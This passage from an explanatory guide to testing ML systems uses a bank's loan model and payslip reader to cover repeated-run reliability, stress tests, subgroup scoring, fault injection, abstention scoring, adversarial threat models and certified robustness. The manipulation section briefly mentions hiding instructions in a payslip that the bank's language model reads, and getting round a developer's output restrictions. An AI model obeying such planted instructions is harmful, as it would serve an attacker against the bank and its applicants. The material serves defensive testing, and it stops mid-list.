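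Other models were less steady. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six attempts, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. Failures rarely affected a whole family. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one question. Different models also tended to fail on the same question. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version of a spatial puzzle but had little difficulty with the other three versions. Testing only one version of each question would miss many of these failures.

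About 73% of wrong answers were errors in reading an image, such as miscounting objects. More computation before answering helped mainly with text and symbols. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its family score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so these scores don't estimate how often the models fail in everyday use. They also don't show that people are more reliable. Four people attempted the original question in each family, and 90.8% of their answers were correct after the researchers removed questions that fewer than three of the four could solve. Nobody asked them to repeat a question or answer its variants, so the study has no human figure to compare with the 86%.

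### Whether capability makes these tests redundant

Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, but they argue that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They expect this to remain true, because researchers keep creating harder tasks as models improve. Two imperfect agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways, as A and B do, so developers need to do more than raise accuracy. A high score on the original wording of a task also doesn't show what happens when a user words it differently.

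The strength of the objection depends on the accuracy and the number of attempts. For an average success rate a, pass^k lies between a^k, if every task has the same chance of success, and a, if each task either always succeeds or always fails. With five attempts and 80% accuracy, it can be anywhere from 33% to 80%. At 97.8% accuracy the range is only 89% to 98%, and at 99.9% it is 99.5% to 99.9%, so a separate consistency test would add little. But if an agent handles the same kind of request 1,000 times a day with 99.9% accuracy, its chance of a day without errors could be as low as 37%.

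In *New Paper*, a blog post about the study's first draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that agents working unsupervised in high-stakes settings would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stopped being a separate concern. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach this. They acknowledge that reliability may still be improving quickly, even though it is improving more slowly than accuracy, and that extending their trend in a straight line would give perfect reliability within three years. They don't expect the trend to continue in a straight line, because they think each tenfold reduction in unreliability will be about as hard as the one before.

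The results for GPT-6.2 Astra partly support the objection, since variation between attempts nearly disappeared as accuracy rose. But those results came from short questions without tools, and the model still failed on particular variants. Repeated tests remain worthwhile for the bank because they cost little and show which kind of failure it faces.

### A test procedure

The bank could test its payslip reader as follows.

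1. Collect about 250 payslips that represent the expected mix of applicants, with the correct income for each. If the reader's accuracy is around 80%, this is enough to measure it to within about 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, even if the reader is perfectly consistent. Extra repeats can't replace extra payslips, because five readings of one payslip are not five independent cases.
2. Read each payslip five times, at different hours and on different days, so that the test covers both busy and quiet periods on the server. For an agent that changes records, restore the database before each run. Where a single error would be very serious, such as sending one customer's data to another, use far more repeats. Under the rule of three, it takes 299 clean runs to show that the failure rate on a task is below 1%.
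3. Fix the model version, instructions, temperature, reasoning effort, tools, length limit and grading method, and use the same settings in service. Lowering the reasoning effort to save money would invalidate the results. On Humanity's First Exam, it reduced GPT-6.2 Astra's family score from 92.4% to 74.3%. The bank should also confirm that the provider hasn't replaced the model. Kelly and colleagues had to leave out Gemini 3.5 Flash because requests for it were going to Gemini 3.6 Flash by the time they ran their evaluation.
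4. If the bank runs the model on its own computers, also record the type and number of chips, the batch size and the number format. Fixing the batch size helps to find the cause of variation, but the test for approval should use batches like those in service.
5. Repeat the test with reworded instructions and then with tool faults, changing one thing at a time.
6. Report the average accuracy, pass^5, the outcome consistency and the number of runs behind it, with confidence intervals that treat all runs of a payslip as one group. List separately the payslips that the reader always, sometimes and never gets right. Count refusals and unfinished answers too. Refusals alone lowered Claude Opus 5.5's family score by 4.4 percentage points.

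Suppose the bank requires 95% confidence that pass^5 is above 95%. In a test of 250 payslips, the reader then passes only if at most six have an error in any of their five readings. A reader with a 99.5% chance of success on every reading would pass this test only about 58% of the time.

Suppose the reader gets 238 payslips right every time, nine right in four readings out of five, and three wrong every time. Its average accuracy is 98.1% and its outcome consistency is 0.98, but it fails the test because it misreads 12 payslips at least once. If the three it always misreads all show weekly instead of monthly pay, the bank can correct the instructions or send such payslips to a clerk. For the other nine, the bank can have the reader process each payslip twice and send it to a clerk if the readings differ. Either change creates a new system, which the bank has to test on payslips it hasn't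 used before.

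## Testing performance under stress and in edge cases

The model passes the bank's stability test if the default rate is at most 6% under each stress on a written list. To write that list, the bank has to work out what could go wrong, turn each hazard into a condition it can reproduce, and decide how severe each condition should be. It then tests the model under these conditions, singly and together, and records how the model fails as well as how often.

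### From hazards to test conditions

The people who work with loans usually know best what can go wrong. A loan officer may know that farm workers bring payslips from four different employers, and the engineer who maintains the credit-record feed may know that it sometimes returns zeros. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) recommends designing stress tests for each application instead of relying on standard benchmarks. The researchers found that a model's result on one stress test was often a poor predictor of its result on another.

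Part of the bank's list might look like this.

| Hazard | Condition in the test | Severity | Acceptable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks mistype amounts | Change one digit of the income | 1%, 5% and 20% of forms | Stay within the limits on defaults and cost |
| The credit-record feed fails | Replace debts with a blank or a zero | One field, then every field from the feed | Pass the application to a loan officer |
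| Recession | Multiply every borrower's odds of default | 2, 3 and 4 times | Default rate of at most 6% |
| Unusual income | Score seasonal workers separately | – | Stay within the same limits as for other applicants |

A stress test proves little if the stress is too mild, but nobody may be able to decide correctly if it is too severe. For *MedQ-Deg*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) asked three radiologists to watch medical images get steadily worse. For each kind of damage, the radiologists marked the point up to which the diagnostic features stayed intact and the point at which diagnosis became difficult but still possible. They also reviewed the finished test and discarded about 8% of the items, because the damage had erased the answer or the question could be answered without the image. The bank could ask an experienced loan officer which damaged forms a person could still decide on.

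The record of each failure should include what the system did, because approving forty bad loans without warning loses a lender a lot of money, while passing forty applications to a loan officer only takes some staff time. Models with similar overall ability can also fail on different cases. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), four leading models did equally well under stress at recognising which cases were urgent. But only GPT-5 reversed judgements it had previously got right, in five of 40 cases with contradictory information.

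### Results by subgroup

The simplest stress test is to score rare groups separately. Suppose a model is right in 95% of all cases but in only 60% of a group that makes up 2% of them. The group lowers the model's overall accuracy only from about 95.7% to 95%. A random test of 1,000 cases would include about 20 from the group, and the model would get about 12 of them right. From that result, a tester could conclude only that the model's accuracy in the group is probably between 36% and 81%. About one such test in 20 would show 16 or more right answers, making the model look much more accurate in the group than it is.

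The remedy is to oversample the group. Suppose the tester draws 300 cases from the group and 700 from everyone else, and the model gets 180 and 670 right. Its raw accuracy is 85%, but this figure is misleading because the group now makes up 30% of the test. To estimate accuracy in use, the tester multiplies each group's accuracy, a, by its share of real cases, w, and adds the results:

overall accuracy = Σ w × a = 0.02 × 180/300 + 0.98 × 670/700 = 95%

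The margin of error for seasonal workers shrinks from about 21 percentage points to 5.5, while the margin for the overall figure grows only from 1.4 points to 1.5. The bank has only 200 seasonal workers in its test data, so it would have to look for more in older files, where the borrowers may differ from today's.

In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested a model that detects abusive online comments and grouped the comments by demographic. The model's average accuracy was 92.2%, but its accuracy on the worst group was 56.0%. A training method that focuses on the worst group raised that figure to 70.0%, still far below the average.

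Subgroup tests can't reveal a weakness in a group that nobody recorded. If the form has no field for seasonal work, the bank won't see a problem that affects seasonal workers, and it may also miss one that affects only young seasonal workers. Testing more groups also produces more false alarms. With 20 groups and a 95% confidence level, about one will look abnormal by chance even if the model is equally accurate on all of them, so the bank should retest any suspicious group on fresh cases.

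### Disturbing one field, then two

Deloitte tests a model's stability by disturbing its inputs one at a time and then several at once, over many random draws. Disturbing one input may do little harm alone but a lot when other inputs are disturbed too.

Suppose the bank's form asks applicants for their existing debts, and the credit-record feed supplies a second figure. Either figure can go missing, and the software reads a missing figure as zero. The bank reruns its 20,000 test cases with each figure missing in turn, then with both missing.

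| Debt figure read as zero | Good borrowers refused | Defaulters approved | Cost per applicant | Default rate among approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1,200 | 300 | 0.21 | 1.7% |
| Applicant's own | 1,150 | 330 | 0.22 | 1.8% |
| Credit record's | 1,120 | 350 | 0.23 | 1.9% |
| Both | 500 | 720 | 0.39 | 3.7% |

Each fault alone leaves the cost below the bank's limit of 0.25, but the two together raise it to 0.39. If their effects added up, the cost would be about 0.24 and the model would still pass. The combined cost is higher because each figure had been a backup for the other, and with both gone, every applicant appears to have no debts.

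The default rate would not have revealed this failure, since 3.7% is well under the 6% limit. Only 5% of all borrowers in the test data defaulted, so even a model that approved everyone would meet that limit. When the bank disturbs the inputs of old loans, it therefore has to rely on the cost limit to detect failures.

Even in a simple model, two errors can together change a decision that neither would change alone. Suppose applicants with a predicted risk above 9% are rejected, and one applicant's predicted risk is 12%. If two errors would each lower that prediction by two percentage points, either one alone leaves it at 10%, and the applicant is still rejected. Both together lower it to 8%, and the applicant is approved.

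Deloitte notes that the most important fields tend to be the most disruptive in linear models, but the relationship is less straightforward in neural networks and decision trees. The bank should therefore test the minor fields too. A form with 20 fields has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, which a computer can test quickly. But random combinations can be unrealistic, because real faults often share a cause. If the feed fails, all its fields disappear at once, so the bank should test that combination first.

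The bank can test some requirements without knowing whether applicants repaid, so it can include refused applicants, whose outcomes it will never see. In one of Deloitte's examples, lowering an applicant's income should not turn a refusal into an approval. To test this, the bank can take the 1,900 refused applicants in its test data, lower each income by 10%, keep everything else the same, and count how many the model approves. D'Amour and colleagues call this a contrastive evaluation because it compares matched versions of the same case. It can expose faults that cancel out in an average.

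A model that ignores income completely would also pass this check, so passing doesn't show that the model is accurate. Lowering someone's income without changing their rent may create a borrower who couldn't exist. A rule that seems sensible may also have exceptions, such as when the state guarantees loans to borrowers on low incomes.

### Faults, simulations and searches

Fault injection means deliberately breaking part of the system around a model, as in the tool-fault test for agents. Australian government agencies must do this under *Statement 28*, which also requires stress tests with simulated edge cases and extreme conditions. The bank could cut off the credit feed halfway through an application, or supply records 90 days old when the model's operating envelope allows only 30. The system should then stop and pass the case on. A fault that still lets the model return a normal-looking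 decision is more dangerous than one that crashes the system, because nobody will notice it.

Developers' assumptions affect what a test with missing data can show. *MuteBench* (2026) tested six designs for models that combine several kinds of clinical data by removing whole channels, such as one lead of an electrocardiogram, or stretches of time within a channel. The models were developed with the same pattern of gaps, so the results show how well they cope with gaps their developers expected, and are weaker evidence of how they would cope with a sensor that fails unexpectedly.

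Simulation can cover conditions that the bank's records don't contain. The model approved 300 borrowers who defaulted and 17,800 who repaid. If a recession multiplies the odds of default by m, and we treat the approved borrowers as one group, then

default rate = 300m / (300m + 17,800)

The rate is 3.3% when the odds double, 4.8% when they triple and 6.3% when they quadruple. The model passes the first two tests and fails the third, and its breaking point is about 3.8 times the normal odds. Reporting the breaking point is more useful than reporting a pass at one severity, because economists can then discuss how likely a recession that severe is. The formula assumes that everyone's odds rise by the same factor. If the odds rise far more for construction workers than for teachers, the result will depend on how many of each the bank has approved.

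A tester can also have software search for failures. The software starts with random combinations of conditions, keeps those that came closest to breaking a limit, varies them and repeats. The bank might search over unemployment, interest rates and missing fields, within ranges its experts consider plausible. (Searching for the change a dishonest applicant would choose is a test of resilience.) The search can find combinations nobody thought to list, but it may return many variants of one failure, and it doesn't show how often any of them would occur.

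Estimating that frequency requires rare-event sampling, which applies the same reweighting as the subgroup test. Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of a self-driving car in fog once in 10,000 trips. Instead of simulating millions of ordinary trips, the tester simulates this event 1,000 times. If the car hits the pedestrian 50 times, the estimated rate is 5% × 1/10,000, or five collisions per million trips. Ordinary simulation would need about 10 million trips to produce 50 such collisions. When the tester draws many different conditions x, the general formula is

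failure rate ≈ (1/n) Σ failᵢ × p(xᵢ) / g(xᵢ)

Here failᵢ is 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise, p is how often the condition occurs in real use, and g is how often the tester drew it. The estimate is accurate only if p is. If pedestrians step out in fog three times as often as the tester believed, the true collision rate is three times the estimate.

### Models that differ only under stress

Two models with equal test scores may respond differently to stress. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this problem, called under-specification, with a simple model of an epidemic in which each infected person initially infects β others a day and stays infectious for D days. Infections first grow at a rate of β − 1/D, and early data determine only this difference. The rate is 0.2 a day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2, so both versions fit the early data equally well. But at the peak,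 about 30% of the population is infected at once in the first version and about 4.5% in the second.

The same problem arises in neural networks, whose training starts from random numbers. D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times, changing only the random starting numbers. They tested the 50 resulting models on ordinary photographs and on severely corrupted versions.

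| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The copies' scores varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and their scores on ordinary images didn't predict which would do best on pixelated ones. The average score matters as well as the variation, because all 50 copies did badly on pixelated images and even the best one would not have been a usable classifier.

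The medical examples are closer to real use. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera missing from their training data than on the standard test. Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. Ten copies of a skin-condition model varied noticeably in accuracy on the 798 images of one skin type, although the researchers treat this result as exploratory.

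The researchers also tested 15 versions of a model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records. The versions scored similarly on ordinary tests. Shifting the recorded time of day lowered their scores and made them vary more between versions, and the effect was greater when the researchers also removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Some versions evidently relied more than others on when and how staff order tests, which can differ between hospitals.

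For the bank, this means training perhaps ten copies of its loan model and running the stress tests on each. It should hold back some of the tests for a final check on the copy it chooses, because the best of ten results is partly due to luck. A pass applies only to that copy, not to every model the bank could train with the same method.

### Corrupted images and new hospitals

The corrupted photographs came from ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It applies 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow and fog, to a standard set of photographs at five levels of severity. For each kind of corruption c, a model f receives a score based on its error rates E at the five levels s:

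CE(f, c) = Σₛ E(f, s, c) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, s, c)

Dividing a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network, stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the average. ResNet-50 made 45% fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images but only about 23% fewer on corrupted ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that corruption reduced the two networks' performance by nearly the same amount.

A model's score on a robustness benchmark depends on which corruptions the benchmark includes. According to *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021), two corruptions overlap when models that withstand one also tend to withstand the other. A benchmark with ten kinds of noise and one kind of fog could therefore mostly measure robustness to noise.

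Koh and colleagues' WILDS benchmark instead uses real changes, such as new hospitals, countries or cameras, across ten datasets. A model that finds tumours in tissue images was right 93.2% of the time on new images from the hospitals in its training data, but only 70.3% at another hospital. The new hospital's images might also have been harder for any model. The researchers tested that explanation in a different task, finding heads of wheat in photographs, by training a second model on images from both the old and the new regions. On the same test images from the new regions, it scored 63.3%, against 49.6% for the model trained only on the old ones. Since the test images were the same, most of that gap must come from the first model's unfamiliarity with the new regions.

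The bank can run a similar test by training on all its regions except one, testing on the one it left out, and repeating this for each region. This won't show how the model would perform in a region unlike any of them. The bank also shouldn't assume that performance will drop at every new site. Koh and colleagues chose datasets with large drops in performance and left out several others, including one on recognising objects from cars in different locations, because the change in data had no appreciable effect on performance.

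### Recent results in medicine

More recent studies have found similar weaknesses in large models that can read images. Liu and colleagues tested 40 of them, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 24,894 questions about medical images with 18 kinds of damage. Accuracy fell as the damage got worse, while confidence stayed high.

They measured confidence by asking each question several times and calculating how much the answers varied, so a model that always gives the same wrong answer counts as fully confident. Confidence is also on a different scale from accuracy. If a model with four options picks one answer 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, its confidence score is only 0.32, even if it is right 70% of the time. The gap between confidence and accuracy at one severity is therefore not very informative, but a gap that widens as images get worse suggests that consistent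 answers are a poor sign of correct ones.

Damaged images can also reverse the ranking of models. In *MedFM-Robust* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest accuracy on questions about clean medical images, at 67.0%, but fell by 36.1 percentage points when the images were damaged. GPT-4o-mini started at 50.0% and lost about six points, so it did better than Gemini on the damaged images. MedGemma, a specialised medical model, lost only 3.1 points on these questions but fell from 65.4% to 22.3% when it had to locate things in an image, so testing it on only one of these tasks would have been misleading.

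In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) replaced the image in each of 40 medical questions with one that made a different answer correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. The researchers acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to interpret, so the whole drop can't be attributed to shortcuts.

*Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models could distinguish two kinds of brain tumour in scans of 90 patients. A scan consists of many slices, and their order shouldn't affect the diagnosis. Reversing it changed GPT-5.4's answer for 5.6% of patients on one type of scan and 14.4% on another, and MedGemma's for 23.9% and 48.9%. Some changes may be ordinary variation between runs, so a tester should first repeat the original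 request to see how often the answer changes when the order stays the same.

These models are older than those in Humanity's First Exam, and newer models may do better. The results are therefore more useful for deciding what to test than for predicting how a current model will perform.

### When a model should decline

If a model can abstain on hard cases, the tester has to check that it does so at the right times. Khoramfar and colleagues told models to answer "unsure" if the evidence was insufficient, and removed every slice in which specialists had marked a tumour or the swelling around it. The models still gave a definite diagnosis in up to 76.1% of cases.

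A model that declines to answer is hard to score because the two obvious methods can give conflicting results. This is how two of the models did on one type of scan, before the researchers changed anything.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy, all 90 cases | Accuracy, answered cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 47 | 35 | 8 | 52.2% | 57.3% |
| MedGemma | 43 | 16 | 31 | 47.8% | 72.9% |

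GPT-5.4 does better if declined cases count as errors, but MedGemma does better if they are excluded. Assigning a penalty to each outcome makes more sense. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong diagnosis and r for a referral, GPT-5.4's total is 35 + 8r and MedGemma's is 16 + 31r, so MedGemma is better whenever r is less than about 0.83. A lower total doesn't make MedGemma's diagnoses trustworthy, since nearly half of its answers on this type of scan changed when the slices were reversed.

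Gu and colleagues found an even clearer scoring problem, in which refusing to answer was the safer response but earned the lowest score. They removed the images from 175 questions that doctors had judged impossible to answer without them. GPT-5 got 37.7% right, well above the 20% expected from guessing, while GPT-4o got 3.4% because it usually refused to answer.

The bank can use the expected costs behind its 9% cut-off to decide which cases to refer to a loan officer. Approving an applicant with default risk q has an expected cost of 10q, and refusing has an expected cost of 1 − q. If a review costs 0.5, including the officer's own mistakes, the model should refer applicants for whom both figures are above 0.5, which means those with a risk between 5% and 50%. If a review costs more than about 0.91, the model should refer no one.

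The test report should give both the error rate and the share of cases referred, overall and for each group. A model that refers most seasonal workers could have a very low error rate while making them wait weeks for a decision. The bank should also have the model decide the referred cases, without acting on the results. If its error rate is no higher on these cases than on the rest, it isn't picking out the hard ones.

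Another approach, described by the National Academies, is conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 99%. For the loan model, the bank would use past cases to find a threshold at which the set contains the true outcome 99% of the time. An applicant whose set contains both "repay" and "default" would go to a loan officer.

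The guarantee holds only if new applicants resemble past cases, and it applies to the average across all applicants. Defaulters make up 5% of the bank's test cases, so if all the errors fell on them, an overall error rate of 1% would mean the set was wrong for one defaulter in five.

Referral based on predicted risk also fails if the model makes a confident prediction about an input unlike its training data. The bank needs a separate check for such inputs. It can reject values outside the operating envelope, measure how far an application is from the nearest training records, or compare the predictions of several trained copies of the model. D'Amour and colleagues found that pairs of ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 24.5% of ordinary photographs but on 50.9% of photographs showing the same kinds of object in unusual settings. Disagreement is a useful warning, but copies with the same weakness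 can agree on a wrong prediction.

The National Academies point out that a system can detect novelty only if it has learned features that distinguish new things from familiar ones. To test this, the bank could train a copy of the model on data that excludes seasonal workers, then count how many seasonal workers the novelty check flags and how many ordinary applicants it flags by mistake.

### Whether invented stresses predict real ones

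A reasonable objection to much of this testing is that the stresses are artificial. A model might cope with computer-generated fog and still fail in real fog. Koh and colleagues cite studies in which models withstood image corruption but not a change of dataset, and one in which a method improved performance on a standard set of photographs but consistently reduced it on satellite images. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite research showing that training a model on one type of blur isn't enough for it to cope with others. The National Academies add that simple changes to an image often can't represent real changes such as different weather.

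Training on artificial stress can still help a model handle real stress when the two are very similar. Koh and colleagues cite a study in which training on artificially blurred images improved performance on real blurry photographs. The effect of one real change doesn't always predict the effect of another either. A new hospital badly affected the tumour model, while new locations hardly affected the recognition of objects from cars.

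The objection therefore casts more doubt on a passed test than on a failed one. If the loan model approves people because their debts are missing from the data, the bank has found a genuine fault, even if the data feed has never failed that way. But a pass in a simulated recession shows only that the model can withstand that particular scenario.

The bank can check some of its stress tests against real events. It can compare its simulated typing errors with mistakes that customers later corrected. For the recession test, it might look at a town where a large factory closed. Suppose the model would have approved 400 borrowers there, and the simulation, which triples their odds of default, predicts 19 defaults. If 40 defaulted, the simulation was too mild, and the bank should use a multiplier larger than three and find out which borrowers it had wrongly treated as safe.

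## Testing resistance to deliberate manipulation

The model passes the bank's resilience test if changing the fields an applicant controls can turn at most 5% of refused applications into approvals. To test this, the bank has to search for the changes a dishonest applicant would choose. It also has to test for manipulation outside the application form, because someone could tamper with the records used to train the model or hide instructions in a payslip that the bank's language model reads.

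### Why random noise can't stand in for an opponent

A model can withstand a lot of random noise and still fail when someone makes a tiny change in the right direction. Treat an input made of d numbers as a point in d-dimensional space. The decision boundary is the surface between refusals and approvals, and r is the shortest distance from the point to that surface. If the boundary is flat, only movement straight towards it brings the point closer. A random direction points mostly sideways. The squares of its d components add up to 1, so the component towards the boundary is typically about 1/√d. Random noise therefore has to be about √d times as large as the worst-case change:

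size of random noise needed ≈ √d × r

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved this relationship, up to constant factors, for linear models and for models whose boundaries curve only slightly. It also matched their measurements on neural networks that classify images. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, obtained the same scaling for both kinds of noise. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, so random noise would have to be almost 400 times as large as the worst-case change.

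The bank's form has only 20 fields, so the factor is about 4.5, but random testing is still a poor substitute for testing against an opponent. If the boundary is flat and all the fields are on comparable scales, a random change twice as large as the smallest successful one overturns the decision only about 1% of the time. An applicant who knows the right direction succeeds every time with a change half that size.

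Attackers don't need control of the whole input either. Fawzi and colleagues show that someone who can search only m randomly chosen directions out of d needs a change of about √(d/m) times the minimum, r. With 1% of the directions, that is ten times the minimum, which may still be too small to notice in a photograph. With five of the bank's 20 fields, it would be about twice the minimum. But the fields applicants control aren't a random selection, and if they include the ones the model relies on most, applicants can get much closer to the minimum.

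### Writing the threat model

A threat model describes an attacker's goals, knowledge and resources, and what the attacker can change. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks, distinguishes three goals for attacks on predictive models like the bank's. An integrity attack produces a wrong decision that suits the attacker, an availability attack stops other people from using the system, and a privacy attack extracts information about the model or its training data. For systems that generate text or images, the taxonomy adds misuse, which means getting round the developer's restrictions on harmful output.

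The bank is mainly worried about integrity, so it starts by sorting the fields on its form by how hard each one is for an applicant to change.

| Cost to the applicant | Examples | Treatment in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | Purpose of the loan, repayment period, card balance on the day of applying | Try every plausible value |
| Substantial | Address, employer, an income that needs a forged payslip | Set a price, including the risk of prosecution |
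| Impossible | Date of birth, past defaults in the credit record | Keep fixed |

The last row depends on the bank's own checks. If nobody compares the date of birth with an identity document, it belongs in the first row.

Real attackers often use simple methods. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, an American identity-checking service, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, showed pictures or videos of someone else, or used deepfakes to claim unemployment benefits. In another case, researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found that 100 were deliberate evasions. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of using optimisation software. Because the sample included only pages marked as uncertain, the count doesn't show how many others got through.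 Still, the evasions suggest that testers should try crude tricks before sophisticated ones.

The threat model also has to specify what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the results. An online form with instant decisions gives anyone black-box access. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The bank can limit repeat applications, but a broker who has seen hundreds of decisions could use them to train an imitation of the model and practise attacks on it, because attacks that work on one model often work on another.

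For this reason the bank shouldn't rely on secrecy. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) recommend assuming that an attacker at least knows the model's architecture and training method and can query it. They also reject artificial limits on the attacker's computing power, because a model isn't any more resilient if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one.

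### Searching the loan application form

The bank's test is unusually simple because applicants can easily change only a few fields. If there are eight possible loan purposes, ten repayment periods and 50 steps of card balance, there are 4,000 combinations for each of the 1,900 refused applications in the test data, or 7.6 million forms in total. At 2,000 forms a second, the bank can try them all in a little over an hour.

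| Fields the applicant may change | Refusals that become approvals | Share of refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and repayment period | 38 | 2% |
| Those two and the card balance | 171 | 9% |
| All three, and income up to 20% higher | 760 | 40% |

The model fails if applicants can control their card balances and passes otherwise. An applicant can clear a card for a day with a cousin's money, so the bank should treat the balance as controllable and fail the model. The bank could then replace the day's balance with the average over the past year, which is much harder to change, and test the new model.

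Falsified income needs a different remedy, because a model that ignored income would be less useful. A real 20% rise in income should turn some refusals into approvals, but a forged rise looks the same on the form. Protection therefore has to come from checking payslips with employers, which makes forgery harder.

The bank's loss depends on the default risk of the applicants whose refusals are overturned, as well as on their number. If a good loan earns 1 unit and a default loses 10, lending to 171 applicants just above the cut-off, with an average default risk of 12%, would cost the bank about 55 units. If their average risk were 37%, the figure for all refused borrowers in the test data, the cost would be about 525 units. The test report should therefore give both the number of overturned refusals and the expected loss.

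Most models have too many possible inputs to test every one, so testers use search algorithms. Vassilev and colleagues warn that methods developed for images often produce impossible inputs in other fields. A search on loan forms might return a form for a 30-year-old who has been with the same employer for 25 years. The bank should exclude such forms, since no applicant could submit one and have it accepted.

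### The smallest change that alters a decision

The bank can measure d(x), the smallest change that alters a decision, by what the change costs the applicant. If c(x, x′) is what it costs an applicant to turn form x into form x′, then

d(x) = min c(x, x′) over all x′ in A(x) with f(x′) ≠ f(x)

If the bank measures the distance to the decision boundary in money, it can compare that distance with what a loan is worth to a dishonest applicant. For a linear model and ordinary straight-line distance, the distance is exactly |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, where w holds the model's weights, x holds the applicant's data and b is a constant. If two fields have weights of 3 and 4 and the applicant's score is 2 points from the boundary, the distance is 2/√(3² + 4²) = 0.4.

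For more complicated models, a tester can usually only find bounds on the cost of the cheapest change that would overturn a decision. A successful attack gives an upper bound. If a change costing €200 overturns a refusal, the cheapest such change costs €200 or less. A proof gives a lower bound, for example by showing that no change costing less than €80 can overturn the refusal. The decision is then safe if the threat model gives the attacker €50 and vulnerable if it gives them €300. If it gives them €120, the tester can't tell until someone finds an attack within that budget or proves that none exists.

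Deloitte labels these bounds the other way round. It says attack algorithms estimate "a lower bound" of the effort an attacker needs, and verification gives an "upper bound" on tolerable changes. These labels are wrong as bounds on d(x), though the wording may come from thinking of the attack as the least effort found so far and of the proof as a limit up to which changes are tolerable. A tester who took the €200 attack for a lower bound would conclude that a €150 attack was impossible.

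A failed attack proves nothing about d(x), because a better search might succeed. The share of decisions that a tester overturns is therefore a lower bound on the share that are vulnerable. An attack test can show that a model falls short of the bank's pass mark, but it can show that the model meets the mark only if the search covers every permitted change, as it did when the bank searched the easily changed fields.

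### Proving that small changes can't work

Random noise can help rule out attacks, although it is a poor way to find them. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a method that works with any classifier. The method makes many copies of an input, adds normally distributed random noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer.

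Suppose the most common answer has a probability of at least p_A under this noise, and every other answer has a probability of at most p_B. Then no change smaller than R can alter the result, where

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For 90% it gives about 1.28, and for 10% about −1.28. With noise of σ = 0.5 and a vote of 90% to 10%, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

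The proof depends on how much a change to the input can affect the vote. Changing the input shifts the cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If the shift is small compared with σ, the new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one, so most of the vote must stay the same. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst case is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. A shift of size s lowers its vote from 90% to Φ(1.28 − s/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. When σ is 0.5, the vote reaches 50% at s = 0.64, and any other classifier that starts with the same vote keeps its majority for all smaller shifts.

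The 90% has to be a lower confidence limit, because the tester sees only a sample of the noise. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies agree, the limit at 99.9% confidence is about 87%, and the radius shrinks to about 0.56.

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on 500 photographs from ImageNet, using 100,000 noisy copies of each one to certify it. Certified accuracy is the share of photographs that the model classified correctly with a guarantee at the given radius.

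| Radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of the same model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A change of size 1.0 could alter one pixel by 255 brightness levels, the full range, or 1,000 pixels by eight levels each. These guarantees are strong against faint changes spread over an image, but guaranteeing larger radii somewhat reduces accuracy on unaltered images. Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds, while a prediction from 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds, so a tester can certify a sample of images in advance and use the faster procedure once the model is in use.

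The guarantee has several gaps:

- It covers the combined vote, not the original classifier. A bank that certified the smoothed model and then used the original to save time would have no guarantee.
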